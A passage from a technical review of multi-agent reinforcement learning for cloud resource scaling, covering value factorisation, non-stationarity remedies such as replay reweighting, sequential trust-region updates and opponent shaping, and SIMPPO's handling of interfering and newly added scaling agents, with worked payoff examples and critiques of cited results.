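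Their method trains in rounds. After each round, it subtracts the payoff of the chosen joint action from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. In the two-agent example, the first round of ordinary QMIX has both agents hold, for a payoff of 0. The −6 for both acting then becomes 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. The best monotonic mixture for the new table assigns 10 to the replica agent acting alone and 2.7 to every other joint action, so the second round finds the best joint action. Tao and colleagues report that the method also beat existing ones in a predator-prey task and in StarCraft.

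Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, took the more radical option of dropping the monotonic condition altogether, letting the mixing network have negative weights. They tested it on a payoff table much like the three-action example, with 12 in place of 8. When agents mostly took the actions that currently looked best and sometimes explored at random, QMIX settled on a payoff of 0, while the unrestricted version found the payoff of 12. For StarCraft and simulated football, they added a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, because more exploration had helped the unrestricted version but not ordinary QMIX. With that reward, the unrestricted version did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN.

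Their explanation for this success is less convincing. Hu and colleagues argue that an unrestricted network can predict every payoff perfectly while its agents choose wrongly, but that training escapes such solutions because they are unstable saddle points. However, the training loss in their analysis is an average of squared errors, so it can't fall below zero. A solution with perfect predictions is therefore a minimum of the loss, and gradient descent can't leave it. The experiments are still encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee that training will escape these solutions.

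The standard versions of these methods choose from a short list of actions, which suits replica counts better than processor limits. It is simpler to prevent the conflict with a role, such as the earlier rule that makes the CPU agent wait until the service has its maximum number of replicas. The replica agent's better action then no longer depends on what the CPU agent chooses at the same time, and even a sum of the agents' values can represent the result.

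### A collaborative value function for cloud scaling

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Elastic Cloud Resource Scaling* (Fang and Gao, 2025) applies centralised training to resource scaling. Each agent manages one unit of resources, observes measurements such as processor use, memory use and queue length, and chooses to expand, reduce or hold. A small forecasting model predicts the next state from recent ones and passes its prediction to the agent's policy.

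The "collaborative value function" is a separate value $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ for each agent, which depends on every agent's action. It is therefore a central critic of the MADDPG kind, with no factorisation. Its training target is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a_1', \dots, a_n')$$

The maximum covers all joint actions, which are impractical to search with many agents. MADDPG avoids this search by using the actions that the agents' policies would choose, and QMIX by being monotonic. Fang and Gao don't explain how they handle the search, or how the value function enters the policy gradient update they use to train the policies.

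A final formula sums the agents' actions, weighted by load and service priority, into one resource adjustment. If two equally weighted agents choose +1 and −1, the adjustment is zero. This would make sense for a shared pool of machines, but if the agents manage different services, one service may need the extra capacity that the other is giving up.

Fang and Gao used Google's public record of more than 12,000 machines over a month. They compared their system with four others, measuring violations of the service-level agreement (SLA), the performance promised to customers:

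| System | Average processor use | SLA violations | Over-provisioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudSim-AutoML | 70.2% | 4.12% | 14.3% |
| DeepRM | 72.4% | 3.85% | 11.9% |
| AutoScale | 74.7% | 2.41% | 9.7% |
| DRL-Scheduler | 76.1% | 1.77% | 7.8% |
| Fang and Gao | 78.6% | 0.92% | 6.3% |

Fang and Gao's system is best on all three measures and has about half as many violations as the runner-up. However, their baselines are strange. The source they cite for AutoScale is about saving energy when running neural networks on edge devices, and the one for CloudSim-AutoML extends a cloud simulator to sensor networks. DRL-Scheduler comes from work on critical notification systems. They don't explain how they adapted any of these to the same scaling task, and they don't compare their system with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, independent PPO or MAPPO.

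The paper also leaves out the number of agents, the reward formula, the definition of an SLA violation and the number of training runs. Google's record covers only what happened under Google's own scheduler, so the results of different scaling decisions have to come from a simulator, which Fang and Gao don't describe. They report robustness scores of 0.93, 0.89 and 0.78 as bursts of traffic get more extreme, but don't explain how they calculated them.

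Fang and Gao credit the improvement to the forecasts and the collaborative value function, but they never tested the system with either one removed. The forecasts alone could account for much of the improvement, since an agent that expects a surge can add capacity before requests start to queue. A better test would be to train the same agents twice with the same forecasts, once with the joint value function and once with local critics. It should also include a count of how often agents make conflicting decisions, as *Coordination Matters* (2026) does for several of the methods above, because processor use and violation rates can improve even when coordination does not.

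## Non-stationarity: when other agents' learning changes the environment

What an agent learns about its actions depends on how the other agents behaved while it was learning. If the CPU agent rarely raises the limit, the replica agent learns that adding a replica works well. Once the CPU agent raises the limit more often, that lesson becomes wrong, although the cluster hasn't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. It can keep agents adjusting to one another without settling.

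### The environment that one agent faces

In a Markov game, the next state depends on everyone's actions. An agent that treats the others as part of its surroundings therefore experiences an average over what they might do:

$$P_{i,t}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i,t}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i,t}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability, at time $t$ in training, that the other agents choose the actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. The agent's expected reward is the same kind of average. The true transition probabilities $P$ stay fixed throughout training, but $P_{i,t}$ changes as the other agents update their policies.

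The proof that Q-learning's estimates converge requires fixed transition probabilities and rewards, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Other agents' learning breaks the first requirement. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that the proof no longer applies when several agents learn at once. If the others stop learning, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process again, even if their policies choose actions at random, as long as the probabilities of those actions stay the same.

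According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), non-stationarity is stronger the less agents know about one another's policies, because two situations can look identical to an agent even when its teammates are about to behave quite differently.

### Workload drift, hidden state and noise

An agent's results can vary for other reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | What changes | Example |
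|---|---|---|
| Other agents learn | Their policies, $\pi_{-i,t}$ | The CPU agent raises the limit 60% of the time instead of 20%, so adding a replica earns 0.4 on average instead of 6.8 |
| The workload drifts | $P$ or the reward function | A software update makes every request heavier, so one extra replica no longer relieves a surge |
| Part of the state is hidden | Nothing, if the hidden part keeps the same pattern | Another customer's job slows the node half the time, and the agent can't observe it |
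| Random noise | Nothing | Response times vary by chance around a stable average |

A daily rise in traffic doesn't make the environment non-stationary if the agent observes the request rate. The rise changes the state, but the same action in the same state still has the same expected result.

In a simulator, an operator can check for the effect of learning by freezing every policy and replaying the same traffic. If an action's average results still shift, something other than learning is responsible. Finding the cause from rewards alone is much harder. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to cooperate on a navigation task and changed the reward function halfway through, after 20,000 episodes. A detector that compared recent smoothed rewards with earlier ones raised about 298 false alarms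 before the change. The same test on unsmoothed rewards raised none, but missed the change in two of three runs.

Smoothing is a more likely cause of the false alarms than the agents' learning, because the unsmoothed detector raised none during the same kind of training. Smoothing makes neighbouring values overlap, but the statistical test assumes that values are independent. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's own detector, which tracks how sharply the smoothed rewards are changing, raised about 11 false alarms and took around 250 episodes to detect the change.

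### How the better action flips

In the two-agent example, let $q$ be the probability that the CPU agent raises the limit. The replica agent's two actions then earn the team, on average:

$$\text{adding: } 10(1-q) - 6q = 10 - 16q \qquad\qquad \text{holding: } 8q$$

Adding a replica and holding earn the same reward at $q = 5/12$, or about 0.42. If the CPU agent raises the limit 40% of the time, adding earns 3.6 and holding earns 3.2. At 45%, adding earns 2.8 and holding earns 3.6, so a small change in the CPU agent's policy changes which action is better for the replica agent. Similarly, the CPU agent does better by raising the limit only if the replica agent adds a replica less than a third of the time.

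Suppose both agents start by holding, and after each surge both switch to the best response to what the other just did. Each finds that acting would have helped, so next time both act and the team gets −6. Each then finds that holding would have been better, so both hold and the team gets 0. They alternate indefinitely, averaging −3 per surge, which is worse than the 0 they would get by always holding.

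If the agents respond in turn, the cycle disappears. When the replica agent goes first, it adds a replica, the team gets 10, and the CPU agent then has no reason to act. When the CPU agent goes first, the agents settle on 8.

Real agents usually learn more gradually, but they can still disrupt each other's learning for a long time. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the randomness of one Q-learning agent's choices as it learned alongside another. That randomness did not fall close to zero, whereas it would for an agent learning alone on a simple fixed task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Multi-tenant Serverless Platforms*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues warn that scaling agents sharing a cluster can also keep adapting to each other endlessly.

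#### Breaking the cycle with inertia

*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) lets all agents update together, so they don't have to agree on an order. Each agent sometimes keeps its old policy at random, which the paper calls inertia.

If each agent in the example keeps its old policy half the time, there is a 50% chance in each round that exactly one of them changes, which ends the cycle. The chance that they are still cycling after ten rounds is about one in 1,000. They are equally likely to settle on 10 or 8.

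Each agent also needs time to work out its best response, so Arslan and Yüksel divide training into long phases. Within a phase, the agents explore and update their value estimates but keep their underlying policies fixed, so each one learns in a stationary environment. They may change policy only between phases.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that the agents reach an equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game, where a series of improvements by single agents can lead from any starting point to an equilibrium. Every team with a shared reward and finitely many states and actions plays such a game. However, the equilibrium need not be the best one, as the outcome of 8 shows. A cluster's traffic may also change before a phase ends.

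### When old experience goes stale

Q-learning with neural networks usually relies on experience replay, in which the agent stores its past steps and trains repeatedly on random samples of them. This reduces the amount of new data the agent needs and makes learning more stable. When several agents learn at once, old samples show how teammates behaved before their behaviour changed.

Suppose half of the replica agent's records date from when the CPU agent raised the limit 80% of the time, and half from now, when it does so 10% of the time. Adding a replica averaged −2.8 in the old records and 8.4 in the new ones, while holding averaged 6.4 in the old records and 0.8 in the new ones. Over all the records, adding averages 2.8 and holding averages 3.6, so the agent learns to hold, although adding is now far better.

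One remedy is to discard old records. PPO collects a new batch of experience for each round of updates and discards the previous one, so it needs more experience overall. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) proposes two ways to keep using old records.

#### Reweighting old records

The first method weights each record by how likely the other agents would be to act the same way now:

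$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

An old record gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 if the CPU agent raised the limit and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if it held. With these weights, the old records give an average of 8.4 for adding, exactly the current value.

The correction is only approximate when agents don't observe the full state, because the other agents' past observations also affect what happens next. With many agents, the weight is a product of many ratios and can vary enormously. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces this variation but makes the correction less accurate. Late in training, when agents rarely explored, most records still contributed little because their weights were tiny.

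#### Fingerprints

The other method adds a "fingerprint" to each record: the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The network can then learn that the same action had different results early and late in training. Two numbers can be enough because the network only has to distinguish the policies its teammates actually had while the records were accumulating, not every policy they might have.

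Foerster and colleagues tested fingerprints and reweighting on StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five. Agents without replay did poorly throughout, worse even than agents using ordinary replay with stale records. Fingerprints greatly improved networks that received only the current observation, while reweighting helped them slightly. Combining the two brought no further gain.

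For networks with a memory of earlier steps, fingerprints helped only in the larger battles. Those networks could already estimate roughly how old a record was from teammates' movements, since erratic movement probably meant they were still exploring, early in training. A scaling agent might be able to do the same with a history of its neighbours' replica counts. Fingerprints would be less reliable if agents joined at different times, because one iteration number wouldn't describe every agent's stage of learning.

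Workload drift can also make records stale, and logging teammates' policies would not correct for that. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) addresses this problem for a single agent by prioritising records according to how much the environment has changed. It reports an 11.54% improvement over the best existing replay methods on simulated robots.

### Smaller policy updates

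If each agent changes only a little at a time, the others may be able to adapt. In the two-agent example, suppose each agent changes its probability of acting by a step size times the difference in value between acting and holding. If both start by holding, a step size of 0.125 reproduces the endless cycle, but with a step size of 0.01 they settle on the best outcome, 10, after 14 updates.

PPO's clip discourages large updates, and Qiu and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this reduces non-stationarity. But the clip applies to each agent separately, and updates that are each reasonable can be harmful together. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents that each choose a number and receive the product as their reward. The agents' choices vary randomly around averages of −0.25 and 0.25, so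 their expected reward is −0.0625.

The first agent gains by raising its average, because the second agent's average is positive, while the second gains by lowering its own. The limit in this example lets each average move by up to 1. If only one agent moved that far, the expected reward would rise to 0.19. If both did, their averages would be 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward would fall to −0.56.

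Steps below 0.5 would avoid the loss here, but repeated small steps would bring both averages to zero, where neither agent can gain by moving alone. If the second agent instead waits for the first to reach 0.75, it finds that it should raise its own average, and moving to 1.25 brings the expected reward to 0.94.

### Sequential updates: HATRPO and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. In each round:

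1. All the agents act at the same time under their current policies, and the training program estimates the advantage of each joint action they took.
2. The program puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent updates its policy.
4. Each later agent updates on the same batch of experience, but the program reweights it to reflect the new policies of the agents before it.

HATRPO sets a firm limit on how far each policy may move in step 3 or 4, while HAPPO uses PPO's clip. Only the updates are sequential, and the trained agents still act simultaneously.

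The method works because the advantage of a joint action always splits into one part per agent, where each part takes the earlier agents' actions as given:

$$A(s, a) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} A^m(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}, a_m)$$

If both agents in the two-agent example act half the time, the average reward is 3. When the replica agent adds a replica, the average reward is 2, so adding has an advantage of −1. If the CPU agent then holds, the reward is 10 instead of that average of 2, so holding has an advantage of 8. The two advantages sum to 7, which is the joint advantage of the two actions (10 − 3). Unlike value factorisation, this step-by-step method splits the joint advantage exactly in any team game.

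Kuba and colleagues prove that the expected return never falls from one round to the next, and that the policies can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, though it may be the worse one. Suppose both agents start by acting half the time, and each switches fully to its better action in a single update. If the replica agent goes first, it holds, because holding averages 4 and adding averages 2. The CPU agent then raises the limit, and they end up with a return of 8. If the CPU agent goes first, they reach 10.

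HATRPO and HAPPO outperformed MAPPO, independent PPO and MADDPG on simulated robots whose body parts separate agents controlled, and the margin grew with the number of agents. But MAPPO and independent PPO shared one network among all the body parts, so the advantage could have come from separate networks as much as from sequential updates. On three StarCraft maps, every method tested won all its battles.

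#### Why sequential updates become noisy

The reweighting in step 4 gets less reliable with more agents. If 16 earlier agents have each made their recorded action 20% more likely, the last agent has to multiply that record's advantage by $1.2^{16}$, or about 18.5. Le and Ta (2026) measured this on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*. The variance of the advantage estimates for agents late in the order was sometimes more than a million times the first agent's.

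Le and Ta fix this by capping the combined weight at 1, which kept the variance at around 1. The cap makes the estimates somewhat biased, but they prove that, with exact advantages, the agents still approach a Nash equilibrium. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The capped version of HAPPO did best overall on the robot tasks and on two of three hard StarCraft maps. On the third, with 27 units against 30, ordinary HAPPO was unstable and MAPPO did slightly better than the capped version. All the methods had separate networks, which makes this comparison fairer than the original one. Capped HATRPO did about as well as MAPPO on the robot tasks, and the case for sequential updates looks weaker. Le and Ta also found little difference between random and fixed update orders.

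Another weakness is that HATRPO gives every agent the same limit on policy change. Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, argue that this slows learning and leads to poor local solutions when agents do different jobs. They instead divide a total limit among the agents, and one of their two versions favours agents that gain the most for a given change in policy. Both versions learned faster than HATRPO and reached higher final rewards. Dividing the limit seems well suited to scaling, where an agent for a busy database may need to change much more than one for a mostly idle service.

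### Different learning speeds

Agents can also avoid chasing each other if one learns much faster. The fast agent settles on a response before the slow one changes noticeably, so each effectively deals with a stationary partner. In the two-agent example, if both start by holding and the replica agent learns faster, it adds a replica and they settle on 10. If the CPU agent learns faster, they settle on 8.

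When two agents with exactly opposite rewards learn at the same speed, their policies can circle an equilibrium forever. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with suitably different learning speeds, the slower agent's policies perform, on average over training, nearly as well as possible against the strongest opponent.

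For a target error of $\epsilon$, the two agents' learning rates scale as $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and $\epsilon^6$. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.1 would require one agent to learn about 30,000 times more slowly than the other. The agents also have to agree beforehand which of them will learn more slowly.

KARMA's simulated attacker and defenders have opposite rewards, but the defenders are four separate agents, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports that independent Q-learning agents with different learning rates converge to an equilibrium in two-player collaboration games.

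### What a central critic changes

A central critic can take the other agents' actions as inputs, which gives it a steadier target to learn. Suppose adding a replica is worth 10 when the CPU agent doesn't act and −6 when it does. If the CPU agent acts half the time, a critic that takes only the replica agent's action as input learns the average value, 2. If the CPU agent starts acting only 10% of the time, the average becomes 8.4, and the critic has to learn it again. A central critic learns the values 10 and −6 separately, and these stay correct however often the CPU agent acts. When decisions have longer-term effects, even the central critic's values have to be updated, because future rewards depend on what the other agents will do later.

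However accurate the critic is, the replica agent's better action still flips at $q = 5/12$.

Steadier values don't always make policy updates less noisy, either. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove that fully trained central and local critics produce the same policy update on average, but that updates from the central critic vary at least as much. In the example, when both agents act half the time, the local critic always scores adding a replica at 2, while the central critic scores it at 10 half the time and −6 the other half.

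This result applies to critics that score actions directly. MAPPO's critic instead predicts the value of the state, so extra information usually reduces the noise, as in the earlier example of a node slowed by another customer's job.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, local critics often did better than central ones. But their theory assumes that critics' value estimates are up to date with the current policies, and this assumption is hardest for local critics to meet when teammates learn quickly. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore expects a central critic to learn more stably with a moderate number of agents, though it finds that both kinds of critic get worse as the team grows.

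### Agents that predict each other's learning

The remedies so far try to limit the effects of other agents' learning. LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, instead has an agent predict that learning and influence it. An ordinary agent improves its return $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ given the other agent's current parameters $\theta_2$. A LOLA agent improves $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the other agent's predicted next update. Its own update follows the direction

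$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

where η is the other agent's assumed learning rate. The second term measures how a change in the agent's own policy would alter what the other learns next, and whether that would help.

In the two-agent example, if the replica agent acts with probability $p$ and the CPU agent with probability $q$, the average reward is $10p + 8q - 24pq$. When both probabilities are 0.5, the replica agent's ordinary term is 10 − 24 × 0.5 = −2, which alone would make it act less. With η at 0.05, the extra term is 0.05 × (−4) × (−24) = 4.8, which is positive because acting more leads the CPU agent to learn to hold. The total is +2.8, so the replica agent acts more. The CPU agent's total is −1.6, so it acts less, and the agents move towards the reward of 10 they get when only the replica agent acts.

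LOLA can also get agents stuck. Two ordinary learners that both start by always acting would back off. But with η at 0.05, the LOLA totals are +5.2 for the replica agent and +0.8 for the CPU agent, so both keep acting and the team stays at −6. Each persists because it predicts that the other will give way. *COLA* (2022) calls this kind of behaviour "arrogant". LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores a term that LOLA leaves out, which makes learning more stable.

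LOLA works best when agents have different interests. Foerster and colleagues tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Ordinary agents learned to exploit each other and scored about −2 per round. LOLA agents learned to cooperate as long as the other did, which yields −1 per round. A similar dilemma arises when two customers' services share a node and each holds more cores than it needs.

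LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or a good estimate of them from its behaviour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists further drawbacks, including that LOLA's calculations are noisy and that it predicts only one update ahead. It also describes newer methods in which an agent learns from experience how its actions affect the other agent's learning, so it doesn't need to know the other agent's learning rule. An operator who controls every agent can train them together, which is easier. When the agents belong to different customers, this kind of influence may be harmful, since LOLA agents also earned more than ordinary agents when the two met.

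### What the convergence guarantees assume

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning by one agent | Finds the best policy | Fixed transitions and rewards; the agent keeps trying every action in every state |
| Best responses with inertia | Reaches an equilibrium | Finitely many states and actions; every agent observes the state; policies stay fixed during each phase; a weakly acyclic game |
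| Sequential updates | Return never falls; policies settle only at an equilibrium | Shared reward; exact advantages; random update order; every action keeps some minimum probability |
| Sequential updates with capped weights | Approaches an equilibrium at a known rate | Shared reward; finitely many states and actions; exact advantages |
| Different learning speeds | Slow agent's policies are nearly optimal on average | Two agents with opposite rewards; both observe the state; both keep exploring; they agree who is slow |

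Scaling agents rarely meet these conditions. They usually observe only part of the state and estimate advantages from limited data. All the guarantees also assume a fixed underlying game, so workload drift can invalidate them even if the agents cope perfectly with each other's learning.

Newer theory relaxes some of the conditions but adds others. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) allows any rewards, provided each agent's state changes independently of what the others do. Services that call one another or share a node don't satisfy this, because one agent's decision can lengthen another service's queue. The paper also describes recent guarantees for games that nearly have a single function that increases whenever any one agent improves its own reward. These guarantees fit a scaling team better, since a shared reward is the simplest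 such function.

### Freezing the policies

Most operators will eventually stop training and keep the policies fixed. The other agents are then a stationary part of each agent's environment until someone retrains an agent, though the workload can still change.

Suppose the agents have learned to earn 10, with the replica agent adding a replica and the CPU agent holding. New replicas then become so expensive that adding one earns −2. If the operator retrains only the replica agent, it learns to hold. The CPU agent still holds, because that was right when the replica agent added replicas. Neither agent responds to the surge, so the team earns 0 when it could earn 8.

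Retraining the CPU agent next would fix this. Updating one agent at a time gives each a stationary environment to learn in, and the team reward shouldn't fall if each agent learns accurately. However, separate updates can't move a team from 8 to 10 in the original example, because both agents would have to change at once.

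## Many agents on one cluster: group averages and agent churn

Retraining agents one at a time is practical when there are only two, but a cloud platform may run hundreds of services, and customers keep adding and deleting them. An agent that took in every other agent's measurements would need a very large neural network, and the number of inputs would change whenever an agent was added or removed. One solution is to give each agent a summary of the group, such as its average processor use.

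In *SIMPPO*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind for serverless functions. They also made one of the earliest direct measurements of what happens when separately trained scaling agents share a cluster.

### Agents trained alone and run together

The test platform was OpenWhisk, an open-source serverless system, on four worker machines with 28 processor cores each. Qiu and colleagues ran 12 functions, which did jobs such as resizing images, compressing files and finding prime numbers. Each function had its own PPO agent, which could change the number of containers, their memory limit or their CPU shares, the weights that divide up a busy machine's processor time. The agent's reward was

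$$r = 0.3\,q + 0.35\,(u_{\text{cpu}} + u_{\text{mem}}) + \text{penalty}$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the function meets its latency target, and otherwise the target divided by the actual latency. The two $u$ terms are processor and memory utilisation. The penalty is −1 for an impossible action or for reversing the previous one, and 0 otherwise.

Utilisation has more than twice the weight of latency in this formula. A function that meets its latency target at 50% utilisation gets a reward of 0.65, while one that takes twice its target latency at 90% utilisation gets 0.78, so an agent could increase its reward by missing its target. The experiments mostly compare agents trained on this same reward, so they are a good test of interference but don't establish that the functions met their SLOs.

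An agent training alone converged after about 300 episodes. Qiu and colleagues then ran all 12 trained agents together. The 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, rose to between 2.2 and 4.8 times its isolated level. When the agents instead trained together, unaware of one another, they failed to converge within the training budget, and the agent for the prime-number function earned 55.9% less reward per episode than it had alone. In a workshop paper earlier that year, Qiu and colleagues had found latencies up to 4.6 times higher with only five functions.

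### How the agents get in each other's way

In one example from experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a function holds 256 of 1,024 CPU shares, or 25%. Its agent adds 256 shares, which would normally give the function 512 of 1,280, or 40%. But another agent adds 512 shares to its own function at the same moment, so the total becomes 1,792 and the first function gets only 28.6%. Conflicts of this kind raised latency by up to 14 times. Because the shares are relative, agents can also keep raising them without any benefit. If every function doubled its shares, each would get the same processor time as before.

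In the other example, an agent tries to add a container that needs 256 megabytes of memory, but the current server has only 128 free. OpenWhisk therefore places the container on a new server, and requests wait while that server starts up. Meanwhile, another agent removes a 128-megabyte container from the original server. If the removal had happened slightly earlier, the new container would have fitted there.

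In both cases, the first agent's action would have been reasonable if nothing else had changed. This is the non-stationarity problem again, but here it can occur even when the agents' policies are fixed. An agent trained alone has never experienced the other agents' actions.

### Sharing a reward and taking turns

*Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning* (Qiu, 2024) describes two simpler remedies that the group tried before SIMPPO. One was to reward every agent with the average of all 12 agents' rewards, without giving them new information. These agents earned 1.4 times as much reward as the unaware agents but 38.2% less than an agent trained alone, and their latency was within 5% of the unaware agents' latency. One likely reason for the limited improvement is that a team reward hides each agent's own effect.

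The other remedy was to make the agents take turns, starting with the one whose function was furthest from its latency target. Training then converged, with rewards within 3% of their level in isolation. Latency was still 21.8% to 67.7% worse, mostly because the agents had to wait for one another. Each decision took about a second, so with more than ten agents, the last in the queue could wait long enough to miss their targets.

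### One virtual agent for all the others

SIMPPO's agents act at the same time and share the average reward. Each agent also has a value network that receives a summary of the other functions:

- the total of their processor limits and the total of their memory limits
- the total of their latest changes to those limits, and to their numbers of containers
- their average utilisation and average latency score $q$
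- the standard deviations of these measurements, which show how much the functions differ

Qiu and colleagues describe this as treating all the other agents as one "virtual agent". The summary is the same length whether there are two functions or 200. Without it, a value network for 12 functions with seven measurements each would need 84 inputs.

The value network is a central critic like MAPPO's, but with a compressed input. In the CPU-share example, the critic can account for the other agent's 512 extra shares, so it attributes less of the disappointing result to the first agent's action.

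#### What the policy needs at run time

According to the paper's text, only the value network receives the group summary, and the policy network is the same as in an agent trained alone. If so, each agent needs only its own function's measurements after training, because it no longer uses the value network.

The paper's diagram is less clear, because it defines an agent's state as its own observation combined with the group summary. Qiu and colleagues also attribute most of the overhead of producing scaling actions to calculating the summaries, which would be unnecessary if the trained policies didn't use them. An operator would need to find out whether the policies use the summary before deploying them, because a policy that does needs a working central coordinator for every decision.

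If the policy has only local measurements, it can't respond to what the other agents are doing at that moment. It can still learn from joint training how they usually behave, and perhaps request more CPU shares to allow for the other agents' requests.

### How well the group summary worked

Qiu and colleagues had increased the number of functions to 27 by the time they ran the main latency test. The 99th-percentile latency was close to that of agents running alone. It rose most for a function that converts text to web pages, from 178.8 to 196.8 milliseconds. Qiu and colleagues report this as a 9.2% loss because they divide the increase by the higher figure. Relative to the latency when running alone, the increase is 10.1%. Functions that mostly wait for data lost the least, at 1.5% to 3.6%, and memory-intensive functions lost the most.

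A hardware shortage probably did not cause the earlier failure, since 27 functions now ran well on a cluster where 12 had interfered badly. ENSURE, a fixed-threshold autoscaler, also performed fairly well, with reported losses of 26.9% to 32.5%. Learned agents that did not account for each other therefore performed much worse than a simple rule.

When Qiu and colleagues replaced the summary with the average of every local measurement, the latency losses were 2.6 to 9.7 times larger. They say redundant inputs made learning harder. But the replacement has only seven averages, hardly more than the number of totals and averages in the original summary. It also leaves out the other agents' latest actions, which caused the trouble in the CPU-share example. Their absence may explain more of the difference than redundancy does.

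The workload limits what these results can show about gradual changes in demand. Qiu and colleagues drew a request rate at random for each step from real Microsoft cloud data, so the load didn't rise and fall realistically over the day. They also used artificial flat and fluctuating patterns. They add that SIMPPO assumes a function takes about the same time for every request, which suits some jobs better than others.

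### When functions come and go

Agent churn is the arrival and departure of agents as customers add and remove functions. SIMPPO's coordinator tracks which agents are running and updates the summaries. The networks can keep the same shape, but the agents still need retraining because the behaviour they learned to expect has changed.

Qiu and colleagues measured this on a larger cluster with up to 20 worker machines, adding hardware in proportion to the number of functions. The table gives the immediate fall in the average reward, with the number of training episodes needed to converge again in brackets:

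| Functions running | 2 added | 5 added | 10 added | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9% (289) | 20.2% (370) | 38.6% (436) | – |
| 20 | 13.3% (234) | 16.6% (326) | 42.7% (455) | 16.2% (309) |
| 50 | 9.3% (146) | 12.8% (243) | 24.2% (290) | 11.0% (249) |
| 110 | 5.9% (136) | 7.7% (186) | 14.9% (196) | 6.5% (132) |

Adding ten functions cut the reward by 38.6% when five were already running and by 14.9% when 110 were. Retraining took 0.8 to 1.8 hours for the largest change tested at each size. Removing functions did less damage than adding them because it introduced no untrained agents.

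Qiu and colleagues conclude that churn disturbs a large group less, partly because averages become more accurate as the group grows. But the ten newcomers make up two-thirds of a group of 15 and only a twelfth of a group of 120, so their poor early results also count for less in the larger group's average. When the proportion of newcomers was similar, larger groups were no less sensitive to them: adding about a tenth more functions cut the reward by 13.3% with 20 running, 12.8% with 50 and 14.9% with 110.

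In the largest group, the average reward fell by 14.9% when ten functions were added to 110. If the new functions had earned nothing and the others had carried on as before, it would have fallen by only 8.3%. So either the new functions incurred enough penalties to make their rewards negative, or the established functions also earned less.

An average can also hide which services are harmed. For example, when a fourth service joined MARLISE's cluster, nearly all the slow responses came from the new service.

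Once retrained, SIMPPO performed about equally well with 20 and 110 agents, and each function's 99th-percentile latency differed by less than 1.9% between the two. But the available hardware had grown with the group, so this is weak evidence of what happens when more functions compete for the same machines.

#### Starting new agents from shared parameters

Qiu and colleagues sort functions into three types by whether they depend most on processor time, memory or data transfer. They train a base model for each type and copy its parameters into every new agent of that type. Each agent then has its own network, which can diverge from the base model as the agent learns.

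Starting from the base models made the drop in reward 20% to 54.8% smaller and roughly halved the retraining time, from about 600 episodes. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which agents repeatedly choose among fixed options, and reaches the compatible conclusion that a new agent adds more uncertainty when its prior information is less accurate.

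Even with this help, agents retrain on the live platform, where they manage running functions before they can make good decisions. If ten functions joined a group of 110 every hour, the agents would spend about 80% of their time retraining. Qiu warns that frequent churn could cancel out the benefit of learning, and suggests that private clusters may be a better fit because their applications change more slowly. For platforms with high churn, Qiu and colleagues recommend rules that don't learn, at least while an agent trains offline.

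#### Later work on changing groups

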